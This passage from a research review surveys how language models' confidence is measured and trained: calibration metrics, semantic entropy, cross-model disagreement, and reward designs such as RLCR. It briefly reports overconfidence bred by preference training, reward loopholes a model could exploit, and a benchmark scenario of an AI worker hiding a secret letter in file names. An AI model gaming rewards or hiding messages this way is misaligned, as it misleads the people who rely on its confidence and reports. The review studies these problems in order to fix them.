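Hedging has a large advantage in the two weak models but none over a stated number in DeepSeek-R1 or Grok 3. Part of its advantage in small models is an artefact, because these models often failed to follow the instructions and the judge gave such replies low confidence. Many of those replies were also wrong, so hedging ranked the answers well even though the models had expressed no doubt. The judge's input also included the question and the explanation, so it may have marked down some answers for visible mistakes. Tao and colleagues checked the judge only in a small experiment, on sentences with one hedging phrase each.

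One measure is not enough to assess a model's confidence. GPT-4.1's token probabilities had less than half the ECE of its stated confidence, but they were worse at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones. Across all the models, ECE and AUROC were only weakly related, and for hedging they were almost unrelated. Neither poor calibration nor poor ranking dominates in this comparison, and both are severe in small models. In the Qwen3 family, going from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.663 to 0.228 and raised its AUROC from 0.526, close to chance, to 0.689.

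The comparison leaves out an average of 17% of responses because the researchers could not extract an answer or a confidence from them. A deployed system would have to handle those responses too.

### Long scientific answers

A short explanation before a multiple-choice answer is an easy case. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested open models on science and mathematics questions.

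The first experiment measured the probabilities that models assigned to the answer letters. In most model families, post-trained models put nearly all the probability on one letter, while base models spread it more widely. Müller and colleagues call this polarisation. Post-training also worsened calibration, as OpenAI had reported for GPT-4, but by very different amounts across models. ECE was substantially higher on arithmetic word problems and graduate-level science than on MMLU, an older exam that mostly tests factual knowledge.

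Tao and colleagues found a seemingly opposite pattern, in which the AUROC of hedging was over 10% higher in subjects they classed as reasoning, such as mathematics and physics, than in subjects such as law and history. Both results can hold, because the first is about the calibration of letter probabilities and the second is about how well hedged wording separates wrong answers from right ones. A model may be far too confident about physics in general and still hedge more on the physics questions it gets wrong.

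For the second experiment, Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 long answers from 12 post-trained models. On multiple-choice questions, the models reasoned about each option separately and judged whether it was correct. After each response, the researchers asked the model to state its confidence and, separately, to choose between "True" and "False". The probabilities of these two tokens give P(True).

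Both methods failed mainly at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The ordinary post-trained models gave only a few different confidence figures, mostly high, which had no meaningful relation to whether the answers were right. P(True) was close to 1 in several models for right and wrong answers alike. Müller and colleagues suggest that a model sticks to one line of reasoning and then rates it as correct. A measure that multiplied confidence over tokens gave long answers too little confidence, because the product shrinks with length. Measuring the agreement between repeated answers worked best.

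Like Model A in the first section, these models need a new signal rather than rescaling. A model can have this problem and still have a low ECE if it is nearly always confident and nearly always right. High accuracy is easier to reach in the second experiment because three of every four options are wrong, so a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time.

The prompt and the task probably explain much of the difference between this poor result and the 2025 comparison. Both teams tested Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 27B, and Tao and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.700 and 0.718 for the models' stated confidence. Tao and colleagues asked for the answer and the confidence together, after a short explanation, whereas Müller and colleagues asked for the confidence after the model had reached a verdict through longer reasoning. No experiment has varied these features one at a time,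 so it is unclear which matters most.

### Hard and easy questions

People are usually overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested for this effect in 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. They report that the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%. Weighting each test by its number of questions lowers these averages to about 81% and 72% but leaves the gap at 9 points.

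The average conceals errors in both directions. The table gives the mean over the 11 models, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Test | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT reading passages | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false questions) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT logic problems | 59% | 84% | +25 |
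| HaluEval (judging a given answer) | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| LifeEval (predicting age at death) | 53% | 61% | +7 |

The LSAT row averages two groups of models. Four models solved 95–97% of the logic problems, while the other seven solved 29–45% and were overconfident by 26 to 55 percentage points. OpenAI's o3 solved 97% and stated an average confidence of 82%, while Llama 3.1 8B solved 34% and stated 89%. A user choosing between these two by stated confidence would pick the less accurate one. How hard a question is depends on the model, and a model's stated confidence is not a reliable guide to whether it can solve the question.

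These tests also differ in subject and format, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. The prompt gives a person's sex and minimum age. The model predicts the age at death and states its confidence that the prediction is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the actual probability. A 20-year margin for a man who has reached 80 is easy, and a 1-year margin for someone of unknown age is very hard.

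At a margin of 1 year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, and the actual probability was 9.6%. At 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by only 46 points while the actual probability rose by 82, so the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Because their confidence did rise as the questions got easier, the main failure on LifeEval is poor calibration.

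An engineer who lowers all of a model's confidence estimates because it was overconfident on a hard exam will make its underconfidence on easy questions worse. The correction needs to be calibrated on questions about as difficult as those that users will ask.

HaluEval tests whether a model doubts an answer it is given. Michael and colleagues supplied the answers, told each model that it had written them, and asked how likely each one was to be right. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average confidence of 96% and o3 gave 54%, while 52% of the answers were true. These averages show that Claude Sonnet 4 was badly overconfident, but they don't show how well o3 could tell true answers from false ones. A model could match o3's average by giving every answer the same confidence, and the researchers do not report an AUROC, which would measure how well confidence separated the true answers from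 the false.

### Models that reason before answering

Models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer often give better estimates of their confidence. Tao and colleagues tested this fairly directly with Qwen3, whose models can run with reasoning on or off. Turning reasoning on improved the uncertainty estimates at every model size. In the models they examined more closely, it also cut the share of highly overconfident answers by more than 20%.

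On LifeEval, the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six others. Accuracy does not explain the difference, because nearly all 11 models predicted ages about equally well. The reasoning models' confidence followed the width of the margin more closely, and its correlation with the actual probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. The reasoning models also gave more precise figures, with 61% of their confidence statements being multiples of 5%, compared with 91% for the others.

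Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory. Michael and colleagues had a model search the written reasoning for signs of the specific life tables behind the test. It found strong evidence in about half of o3's answers and more than 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found such evidence in only 3 of 1,502 answers from the other two reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Their ECEs were 0.040 and 0.063, lower than the 0.085 of GPT-4o, the best of the six other models. Memorised tables therefore do not seem to account for the whole advantage.

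The benefit depends on the task and the developer. Claude Sonnet 4 did well on LifeEval but had an ECE of 0.45 on HaluEval, the worst of all 11 models. In the experiment by Müller and colleagues, reasoning reduced the polarisation of letter probabilities in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models but not in OpenAI's gpt-oss models or Mistral's Magistral. Yet on the hardest questions, the gpt-oss models' stated confidence was the most closely related to accuracy. Müller and colleagues suspect that the developers' training methods explain these differences, but they can't check because the developers haven't published enough detail.

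Reasoning can also improve calibration without improving ranking. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had an accuracy of 0.915 in the comparison by Tao and colleagues. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.075, among the lowest, but an AUROC of only 0.578. High confidence was usually justified because most of its answers were correct, but its confidence did little to distinguish the correct answers from the wrong ones.

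### Forecasts with a known true probability

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's confidence with the correct probability by simulating small worlds whose rules fix the exact probability of every outcome. Exam questions don't allow this comparison because they show only whether an answer was right. In each test, the model reads a short memo and estimates the chance that a journal accepts a paper, that a company defaults on its debt, or that an AI worker has hidden a secret letter in a file name. The memo omits some of the facts that decide the outcome, so even a perfect forecaster would be uncertain.

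The file-name case shows how the calculation works. The worker hides the letter half the time. When it does, it puts the secret letter at a fixed position in an otherwise random string. Suppose the memo says that the secret letter is one of the eight from a to h, and the string has a "b" at that position. A hidden letter would be "b" with probability 1/8, and a random one with probability 1/26. The chance that the worker hid the letter is then

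$$\frac{1/8}{1/8 + 1/26} = \frac{26}{34} \approx 0.765$$

Dai and colleagues score a reported probability $q$ against the true probability $p$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

It is zero when $q$ matches the true probability and grows quickly when $q$ is extreme. If the true probability is 0.5, reporting 0.6 gives 0.02, and reporting 0.9 gives 0.51.

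The researchers compared 16 models, showing each 25 example memos with their outcomes. Eight were ordinary generative models, and eight were "decision models", a newer type that returns a probability directly instead of writing text. Two generative models had the lowest average divergence, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on peer review and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the other two tasks. Cheaper decision models often gave better estimates than other models at a similar price.

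A longer test gave two of the models between 0 and 50 examples. On peer review, the divergence of Jev, a decision model, fell from 0.248 without examples to 0.203 with 50, but the divergence of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper generative model from OpenAI, rose from 0.199 to 0.411. A forecaster who ignored the memos and always gave the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% would score about 0.36, according to the paper's figures for that world. Luna therefore did better than this forecaster when given no examples, but worse when given 50. Its estimates did not reach the extremes of 0.001 or 0.999, so claims of complete certainty do not explain the rise. On credit risk, however, examples improved both models' results.

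These results show that the prompt can matter a lot even when the model and the cases stay the same, and that relevant evidence in a prompt can make a model's probabilities worse. However, KL divergence does not separate poor calibration from poor ranking. The forecaster who always gives 24.1% is perfectly calibrated, like Model A, but still scores badly. The benchmark also tests forecasts of outside events, not a model's judgement of its own answers, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

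Researchers can also use known probabilities to check calibration measures. Dai and colleagues scored the true probabilities, which no forecaster could improve on, with a measure based on the largest calibration gap in any of about 50 subgroups. The estimated error was above zero at every sample size they tried, because chance alone produces gaps in small groups. Chance can also produce small differences in measured calibration between models on short tests. For instance, the LSAT results of Michael and colleagues rest on 86 questions, which is too few to separate models whose ECEs differ by a point or two. But chance cannot explain gaps of 50 points between confidence and accuracy.

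## Experiments on agreement between repeated answers

In Müller and colleagues' experiment on long scientific answers, agreement between repeated answers was a better measure of uncertainty than any estimate based on a single answer. If a model has learned a fact, it should give the same answer each time, and otherwise its answers should vary. Because a model can word the same answer in many ways, the answers have to be compared by meaning.

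Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy for this purpose in 2023. Farquhar and colleagues made the method prominent with a 2024 article in *Nature*, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

### From sampled answers to a score

Semantic entropy takes four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Compare the answers in pairs with an entailment model, which judges whether one statement follows from another. Two answers go in the same group if each follows from the other.
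3. Estimate the probability $p(C_i \mid x)$ of each group $C_i$. The simplest estimate is the group's share of the samples.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_i p(C_i \mid x)\,\ln p(C_i \mid x)$$

The score is in nats because the formula uses the natural logarithm. Ten answers with one meaning score 0, and ten answers with ten different meanings score $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. The score depends on grouping the answers correctly. If the entailment model misses a paraphrase, it splits one group in two and the score rises, even though the answers in both groups mean the same thing.

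Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a family of graph-based methods that avoid strict grouping. These give every pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1. One of them, Deg, is 1 minus the average similarity. Another, EigV, estimates how many different meanings the answers contain. It puts the similarities in a matrix $W$ and the row totals in a diagonal matrix $D$, finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of $I - D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}$, and computes

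$$\mathrm{EigV}(x) = \sum_k \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k)$$

If every similarity is exactly 0 or 1, the result is the number of groups. Partial similarities give fractions, so two answers with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.33 meanings.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Deg | EigV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with one meaning | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Split 9 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 2 |
| Split 5 to 5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2 |

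Suppose a user asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra" nine times and "Sydney" once. The semantic entropy is $-(0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.33$. If the model instead answers "Sydney" nine times and "Canberra" once, the semantic entropy is still 0.33, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups of answers with the same meaning. Any entropy threshold that accepts the right answer in the first case therefore also accepts the wrong answer in the second.

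If a model gives one answer five times and a different answer five times, the entropy is 0.69. If the user asked for the capital of Australia and the two answers are "Canberra" and "Sydney", the model is probably guessing. But if the user asked for a princess in the film *Frozen* and the two answers are "Elsa" and "Anna", all ten answers are right.

### Mistakes that a model repeats

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident wrong answers to questions that a model can answer correctly. They selected trivia and search questions that the model repeatedly answered correctly, then placed each question in a different prompt. In one prompt, a child asks for help with a school project. The other prompt describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test, and contains deliberate spelling mistakes.

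The researchers measured the model's certainty by the probability of the first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a set with equal numbers of each. These thresholds classed between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers as certain.

Post-training made Mistral-7B more certain of its wrong answers. With the child's prompt, about 20% of the base model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the post-trained version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. The larger Gemma-2-27B was as certain of its wrong answers as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

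Any imperfect measure of certainty will rate some wrong answers as certain by chance, so Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced confident errors with both prompts. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions in both sets of errors divided by the number in at least one. For a Llama model on trivia questions, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, the similarity was 16.7%, compared with 2.7% for random selections from the model's errors. Confident errors therefore depend partly on the question.

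The researchers chose prompts that produced many errors, so these percentages do not show how common repeated errors are in ordinary use. They also left out questions on which a model has learned the wrong answer. Because the models answered the plain question correctly, one possible remedy is to sample answers to several versions of the prompt, which should reveal disagreement. But a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it however the user phrases the question.

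### Are these methods only clustering?

Chen and colleagues argue in a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML that the main uncertainty methods for language models are all forms of unsupervised clustering, which sorts unlabelled items into groups. Clustering can measure how well separated the groups are, but not whether any of them is correct.

Swapping "Canberra" and "Sydney" throughout a set of samples doesn't change the semantic entropy, Deg or EigV scores.

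The argument applies much less well to P(True), the probability a model assigns to its finished answer being true. Chen and colleagues plot the activations of Qwen2.5-32B as it makes this estimate and show that answers with a high P(True) lie in a different region from those with a low one. But the model computes P(True) from its activations, so we should expect some separation, even if the estimates were perfectly accurate. P(True) also depends on what the answer says, so replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" can change it.

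Chen and colleagues acknowledge that P(True) divides up the model's internal space rather than a set of answers. It can still fail on confident errors, as it did in the experiment by Müller and colleagues. When it does, the model has misjudged the answer's content, which semantic entropy never assesses.

The position paper also compares which questions each method rates as most uncertain, using Qwen2.5-32B on QASC, a set of school science questions. The table gives the Jaccard similarity between the methods' lists, with the last row calculated for lists drawn at random.

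| Methods compared | Most uncertain 10% | Most uncertain 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 | 0.229 |
| Semantic entropy and EigV | 0.134 | 0.266 |
| EigV and P(True) | 0.224 | 0.404 |
| Two random lists | 0.053 | 0.176 |

With 1,000 questions, each method's top 10% would contain 100. Semantic entropy would share about 15 questions with P(True) and 24 with EigV, while EigV and P(True) would share about 37. Two random lists of 100 would share about 10. An engineer who switched from one method to another would therefore send mostly different questions to a human checker.

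The low overlap between these methods is a useful practical warning, but it fits poorly with the claim that they all do the same thing. EigV and semantic entropy both measure the spread of sampled answers, yet EigV agrees more with P(True), the method that does not use repeated samples, than with semantic entropy. Low overlap also doesn't show that every method is bad, because one could be good and the others poor.

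Chen and colleagues argue that AUROC can be high even when a method misses many confident errors. Suppose all the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones have no spread, while the other 70% of wrong answers have some. The AUROC is $0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.85$, but no threshold can catch the 30% without rejecting every right answer. The paper proposes reporting the share of errors a method catches while rejecting fewer than 0.1% of right answers. Measuring this would take thousands of right answers, since 0.1% of 1,000 is a single answer.

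They also criticise the common practice of reporting results only at a method's best settings. The sampling temperature controls how random a model's answers are. As it approaches zero, the model gives the same answer every time and AUROC often falls to 0.5. They want researchers to report results over the whole range of temperatures.

Chen and colleagues consider a method to have failed in its main safety objective if it gives high confidence to a specific factual error. The accept-or-check rule from the first section supports a milder view, because a filter that catches 70% of errors can greatly reduce the expected loss, provided its users know that it misses the other 30%.

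### Why agreement works when there is one right answer

Spread ignores content but still predicts errors on many questions. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities for different meanings and $p^*$ the true distribution of answers. They split total uncertainty into two parts:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p_i}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p^*_i}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_i p^*_i \ln\frac{p^*_i}{p_i}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

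The aleatoric part is the entropy of the true distribution of answers. The epistemic part is the KL divergence between that distribution and the model's, the same measure Dai and colleagues used to score forecasts. If a question has only one right answer $y^*$, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is $-\ln p(y^*)$, the model's loss on that question.

High entropy then guarantees a substantial loss, because a model that spreads its probability over many meanings cannot assign much to any one of them, including the right one.

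Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. If the entropy is at most 0.33, one meaning has a probability of at least 0.9. If that meaning is wrong, the right one has at most 0.1, and the loss is at least $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$. A model with a low average loss cannot make many such errors. For example, if the average loss is 0.2 and 70% of questions have an entropy of at most 0.33, the share of those questions with a confident error is at most

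$$\frac{0.2}{2.30 \times 0.7} \approx 12\%$$

With an average loss of 1, the limit would be 62%. Agreement is therefore a better guide on subjects the model knows well. Even there, the theorem only limits the number of confident errors and doesn't identify them.

Experiments support this explanation. Tomov and colleagues tested six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that they treat as having one right answer each. Semantic entropy correctly ranked two questions by the model's epistemic uncertainty 73% to 91% of the time, where chance is 50%. Of the 21 methods in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, the agreement measures Deg and EigV did best. On questions like these, agreement is a much better guide than chance, though Chen and colleagues are right that it is not the same as correctness.

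### Questions with several right answers

The guarantee depends on the question having one right answer. To test what happens without that condition, Tomov and colleagues took questions from two existing collections, AmbigQA and the dataset that Yang, Yoo and Lee introduced in *MAQA*, and estimated the true distribution of right answers from how often English Wikipedia states each one. For a question about a princess in *Frozen*, they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. For a question asking for one essential component of the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen.

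The new versions, MAQA∗ and AmbigQA∗, have 468 and 2,553 questions. The table shows the range of ranking scores across the six models. The last row uses an ensemble of three different models.

| Method | TriviaQA | AmbigQA∗ | MAQA∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.57–0.65 |
| Disagreement within the ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |

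Tomov and colleagues describe the results on ambiguous questions as close to random. This is accurate for MAQA∗, but semantic entropy was still somewhat informative on AmbigQA∗. On the most ambiguous questions, several methods scored below 0.5, which means they ranked the cases in the wrong order.

A short proof shows why spread alone cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Take any distribution $p$ over $K$ possible answers:

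1. If the true distribution happens to equal $p$, epistemic uncertainty is zero.
2. At least one answer has a probability of $1/K$ or less under $p$. If that answer is the only right one, epistemic uncertainty is at least $\ln K$.

Any score computed only from $p$ has the same value in both cases. With a 5 to 5 split, epistemic uncertainty is 0 if the two answers are equally valid and 0.69 if only one is right. With a 9 to 1 split, it is 0 if the true distribution is also 9 to 1, and 2.30 if the rare answer is the only right one. More samples would not help, because they only improve the estimate of $p$. The proof does not rule out that other information could help, such as the wording of the question or the model's activations. The probes used activations but did little better.

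These results are weaker evidence about wrong answers than they seem. Suppose a model gives "oxygen" a probability of 0.98 on the fire triangle question and "heat" and "fuel" 0.01 each. All its answers are right, but its epistemic uncertainty is about 2.2, the same as if it gave a probability of 0.11 to the only right answer to another question. The test measures whether a model's answers vary in the same proportions as statements in Wikipedia, which may not matter to a user who needs only one valid answer.

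Earlier work on MAQA also reached a more favourable conclusion. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports that Yang and colleagues found that entropy and agreement remained robust on questions with several answers, while stated confidence got significantly worse. Yang and colleagues asked models to list all the valid answers at once, so probability was not split between different answers.

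### Separating the sources of uncertainty

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions to measure the effect on wrong answers more directly. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another accepts any of several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third omits information needed to answer it, and the model gets credit only for asking for clarification.

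The study tested 16 methods of estimating uncertainty on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. It used the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as the system rejects the most uncertain ones. Random rejection scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | Clear and incomplete questions mixed | All three types |
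|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability of one answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic entropy lost about a quarter of its value on questions with several right answers, but it remained far better than rejecting answers at random. Ambiguity therefore seems to do less harm to finding wrong answers than to matching a distribution. The probability of a single answer did almost as well as semantic entropy and did not require repeated sampling. Stated confidence was slightly better than either measure on clear questions but much worse on those with several right answers.

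Another approach is to detect ambiguity first and interpret the uncertainty score in light of it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", which could be answered with either dyslexia or an anagram. They trained separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions and combined them using an estimate of ambiguity. Using ambiguity information improved error prediction for all six uncertainty measures they tested, in some cases by more than 10 points of prediction–rejection ratio.

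The method depends on recognising ambiguous questions, which is difficult. For Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, semantic entropy detected them with an AUROC of 0.54, little better than chance, while classifiers trained on activations reached 0.71 to 0.73. On TriviaQA, no feature did better than 0.57. About 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, so some of the questions that other experiments treat as clear are not.

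*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) proposes detecting ambiguous questions without using answers. The method has a language model write possible clarifications of the question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. For "When did the series *The Office* end?", the clarifications might specify the American or the British version.

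Answers can be misleading here because they also depend on what the model has learned. A model that has learned only about the American series may give the same date for both versions, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer two paraphrases of one clear question differently, which makes the question look ambiguous. On three benchmarks, the new method raised the average AUROC for detecting ambiguous inputs from 60.85% to 63.34% and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. However, it still misses a lot of ambiguity and doesn't cover clear questions with several right answers, such as the one about *Frozen*.

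### Comparing answers from different models

Other models may help with the errors that one model repeats. If a model answers "Sydney" ten times and four other models answer "Canberra", the disagreement is a warning that repeated sampling from the first model cannot give. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this idea into a score with three parts:

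- Self-disagreement is 1 minus the average similarity between a model's own answers, the same as Deg.
- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the comparison models.
- Cross-model disagreement is total uncertainty minus self-disagreement.

In the Sydney example, if different cities have a similarity of 0, self-disagreement is 0 and the other two scores are 1. The paper calls self-disagreement "aleatoric" and cross-model disagreement "epistemic", but a model that guesses because it lacks knowledge also disagrees with itself.

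Hamidieh and colleagues use existing models from different companies instead of training an ensemble. Hamidieh says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that this simple choice worked better than more complex ones. The main experiments compared two answers from each of five models with ten answers from one model, so the number of samples was equal.

Those experiments covered ten tasks and five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than self-disagreement on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, 0.14 on conversational questions and 0.13 on translation from German. The most direct evidence that the method detects repeated errors comes from the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, among which wrong answers had significantly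 higher cross-model disagreement than right ones.

The method also helped with larger commercial models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions used in the experiments on guessing. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58, still close to chance, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Accuracy improved less than ranking did. When the system rejected the most uncertain 20% of answers, accuracy on the rest was 66.2% with self-disagreement and 69.2% with total uncertainty on HotpotQA, and 69.0% and 70.2% on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy was lower with total uncertainty (73.0%) than with self-disagreement (75.0%).

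Comparing models does not solve the problem of questions with several right answers. If one model always answers "Elsa" and the others always answer "Anna", cross-model disagreement is at its maximum even though both answers are right. Hamidieh and colleagues found that cross-model disagreement worked best on tasks where models that know the answer give the same one, and worst on summarisation, where many summaries are acceptable. The ensemble that Tomov and colleagues tested used a different formula but had a similar weakness. Its ranking score was at least 0.85 on TriviaQA but about 0.5 on MAQA∗.

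The comparison also fails when all the models make the same mistake. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that models with similar training data may agree on a false answer, which makes total uncertainty low. Using models from different companies reduces this risk only to the extent that their errors differ.

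## Experiments on training

Unlike repeated sampling and comparisons between models, training changes the model itself, and it often makes the model overconfident. The best-known evidence is a pair of plots from OpenAI showing that GPT-4's calibration declined after post-training. Two plots of one model can't show which step of post-training caused the decline. Later experiments examined the steps separately and tried to train models to express confidence more accurately.

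### How preference training raises confidence

Many developers post-train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

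The reward model learns to give higher scores to features that tend to appear in chosen answers. If confident wording is one of them, training the chatbot on those scores makes it sound confident whether or not it is right.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for a bias toward confident answers. They took answers from a standard test set and made two copies of each, adding a random confidence figure of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even for answers that the test set marks as worse. When the worse answer in a pair had the high figure and the better answer had the low one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without figures.

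The researchers also compared two chatbots with their versions from before preference training. On commonsense questions, the earlier versions' stated confidence varied widely, while the later versions mostly gave figures near the top of the scale.

The reward model's bias towards high confidence figures cannot fully explain why calibration gets worse. Leng and colleagues also ran standard preference training with prompts that did not ask for a confidence figure. Calibration still got worse, even though the reward model had few figures to score, if any. Confident wording in ordinary answers may have caused this, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

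One of their two remedies retrains the reward model to prefer high figures on better answers and low figures on worse ones. With Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by 6.44 percentage points compared with standard preference training, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

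Here $\hat{r}$ is the score of the answer without its confidence figure, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 above average gains 1 point if the chatbot states full confidence and loses 1 point if it states zero confidence. For an answer that scores 1 below average, the gain and loss are reversed.

Both remedies lowered ECE in the tests. But the adjusted score is linear in $s$, so the highest reward always comes from stating a confidence of 0 or 1. A model whose answer is only slightly better than average gets the highest reward by stating a confidence of 1. This reward therefore teaches a model to sort its answers into good and bad rather than to state the probability that each is right.

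### A reward for accurate confidence

When answers can be checked, developers can train without a reward model. They usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing, as benchmark grading does. Confidence figures do not affect this reward, so it does not encourage the model to make them accurate.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $q$. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

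$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The penalty is $(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and $q^2$ with probability $1-p$, so its average is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model controls only $q$ in this expression, and the penalty is smallest when $q = p$. For example, when $p = 0.7$, stating 0.7 earns an average reward of 0.49, stating 0.5 earns 0.45, and stating 1 earns 0.40.

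The penalty alone would be a bad reward, because a model could avoid it entirely by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0. Adding the point for a right answer removes this loophole. When $q = p$, the average total reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, starting from 0 for the absurd answer, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities would not work here. The logarithmic score has no limit on its penalty. With it, the average reward for accurate confidence is $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. On any harder question, the model would therefore earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer.

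### Results inside and outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

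| | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Six other sets: AUROC | Six other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reward, separate trained classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

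Training with the ordinary reward raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 63.0%. The trained model's ECE and Brier score were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, the same results as a model that gets 37% of the questions wrong and always states 100% confidence. Its ECE was still better than the base model's because it answered more questions correctly. On the other six datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE got worse.

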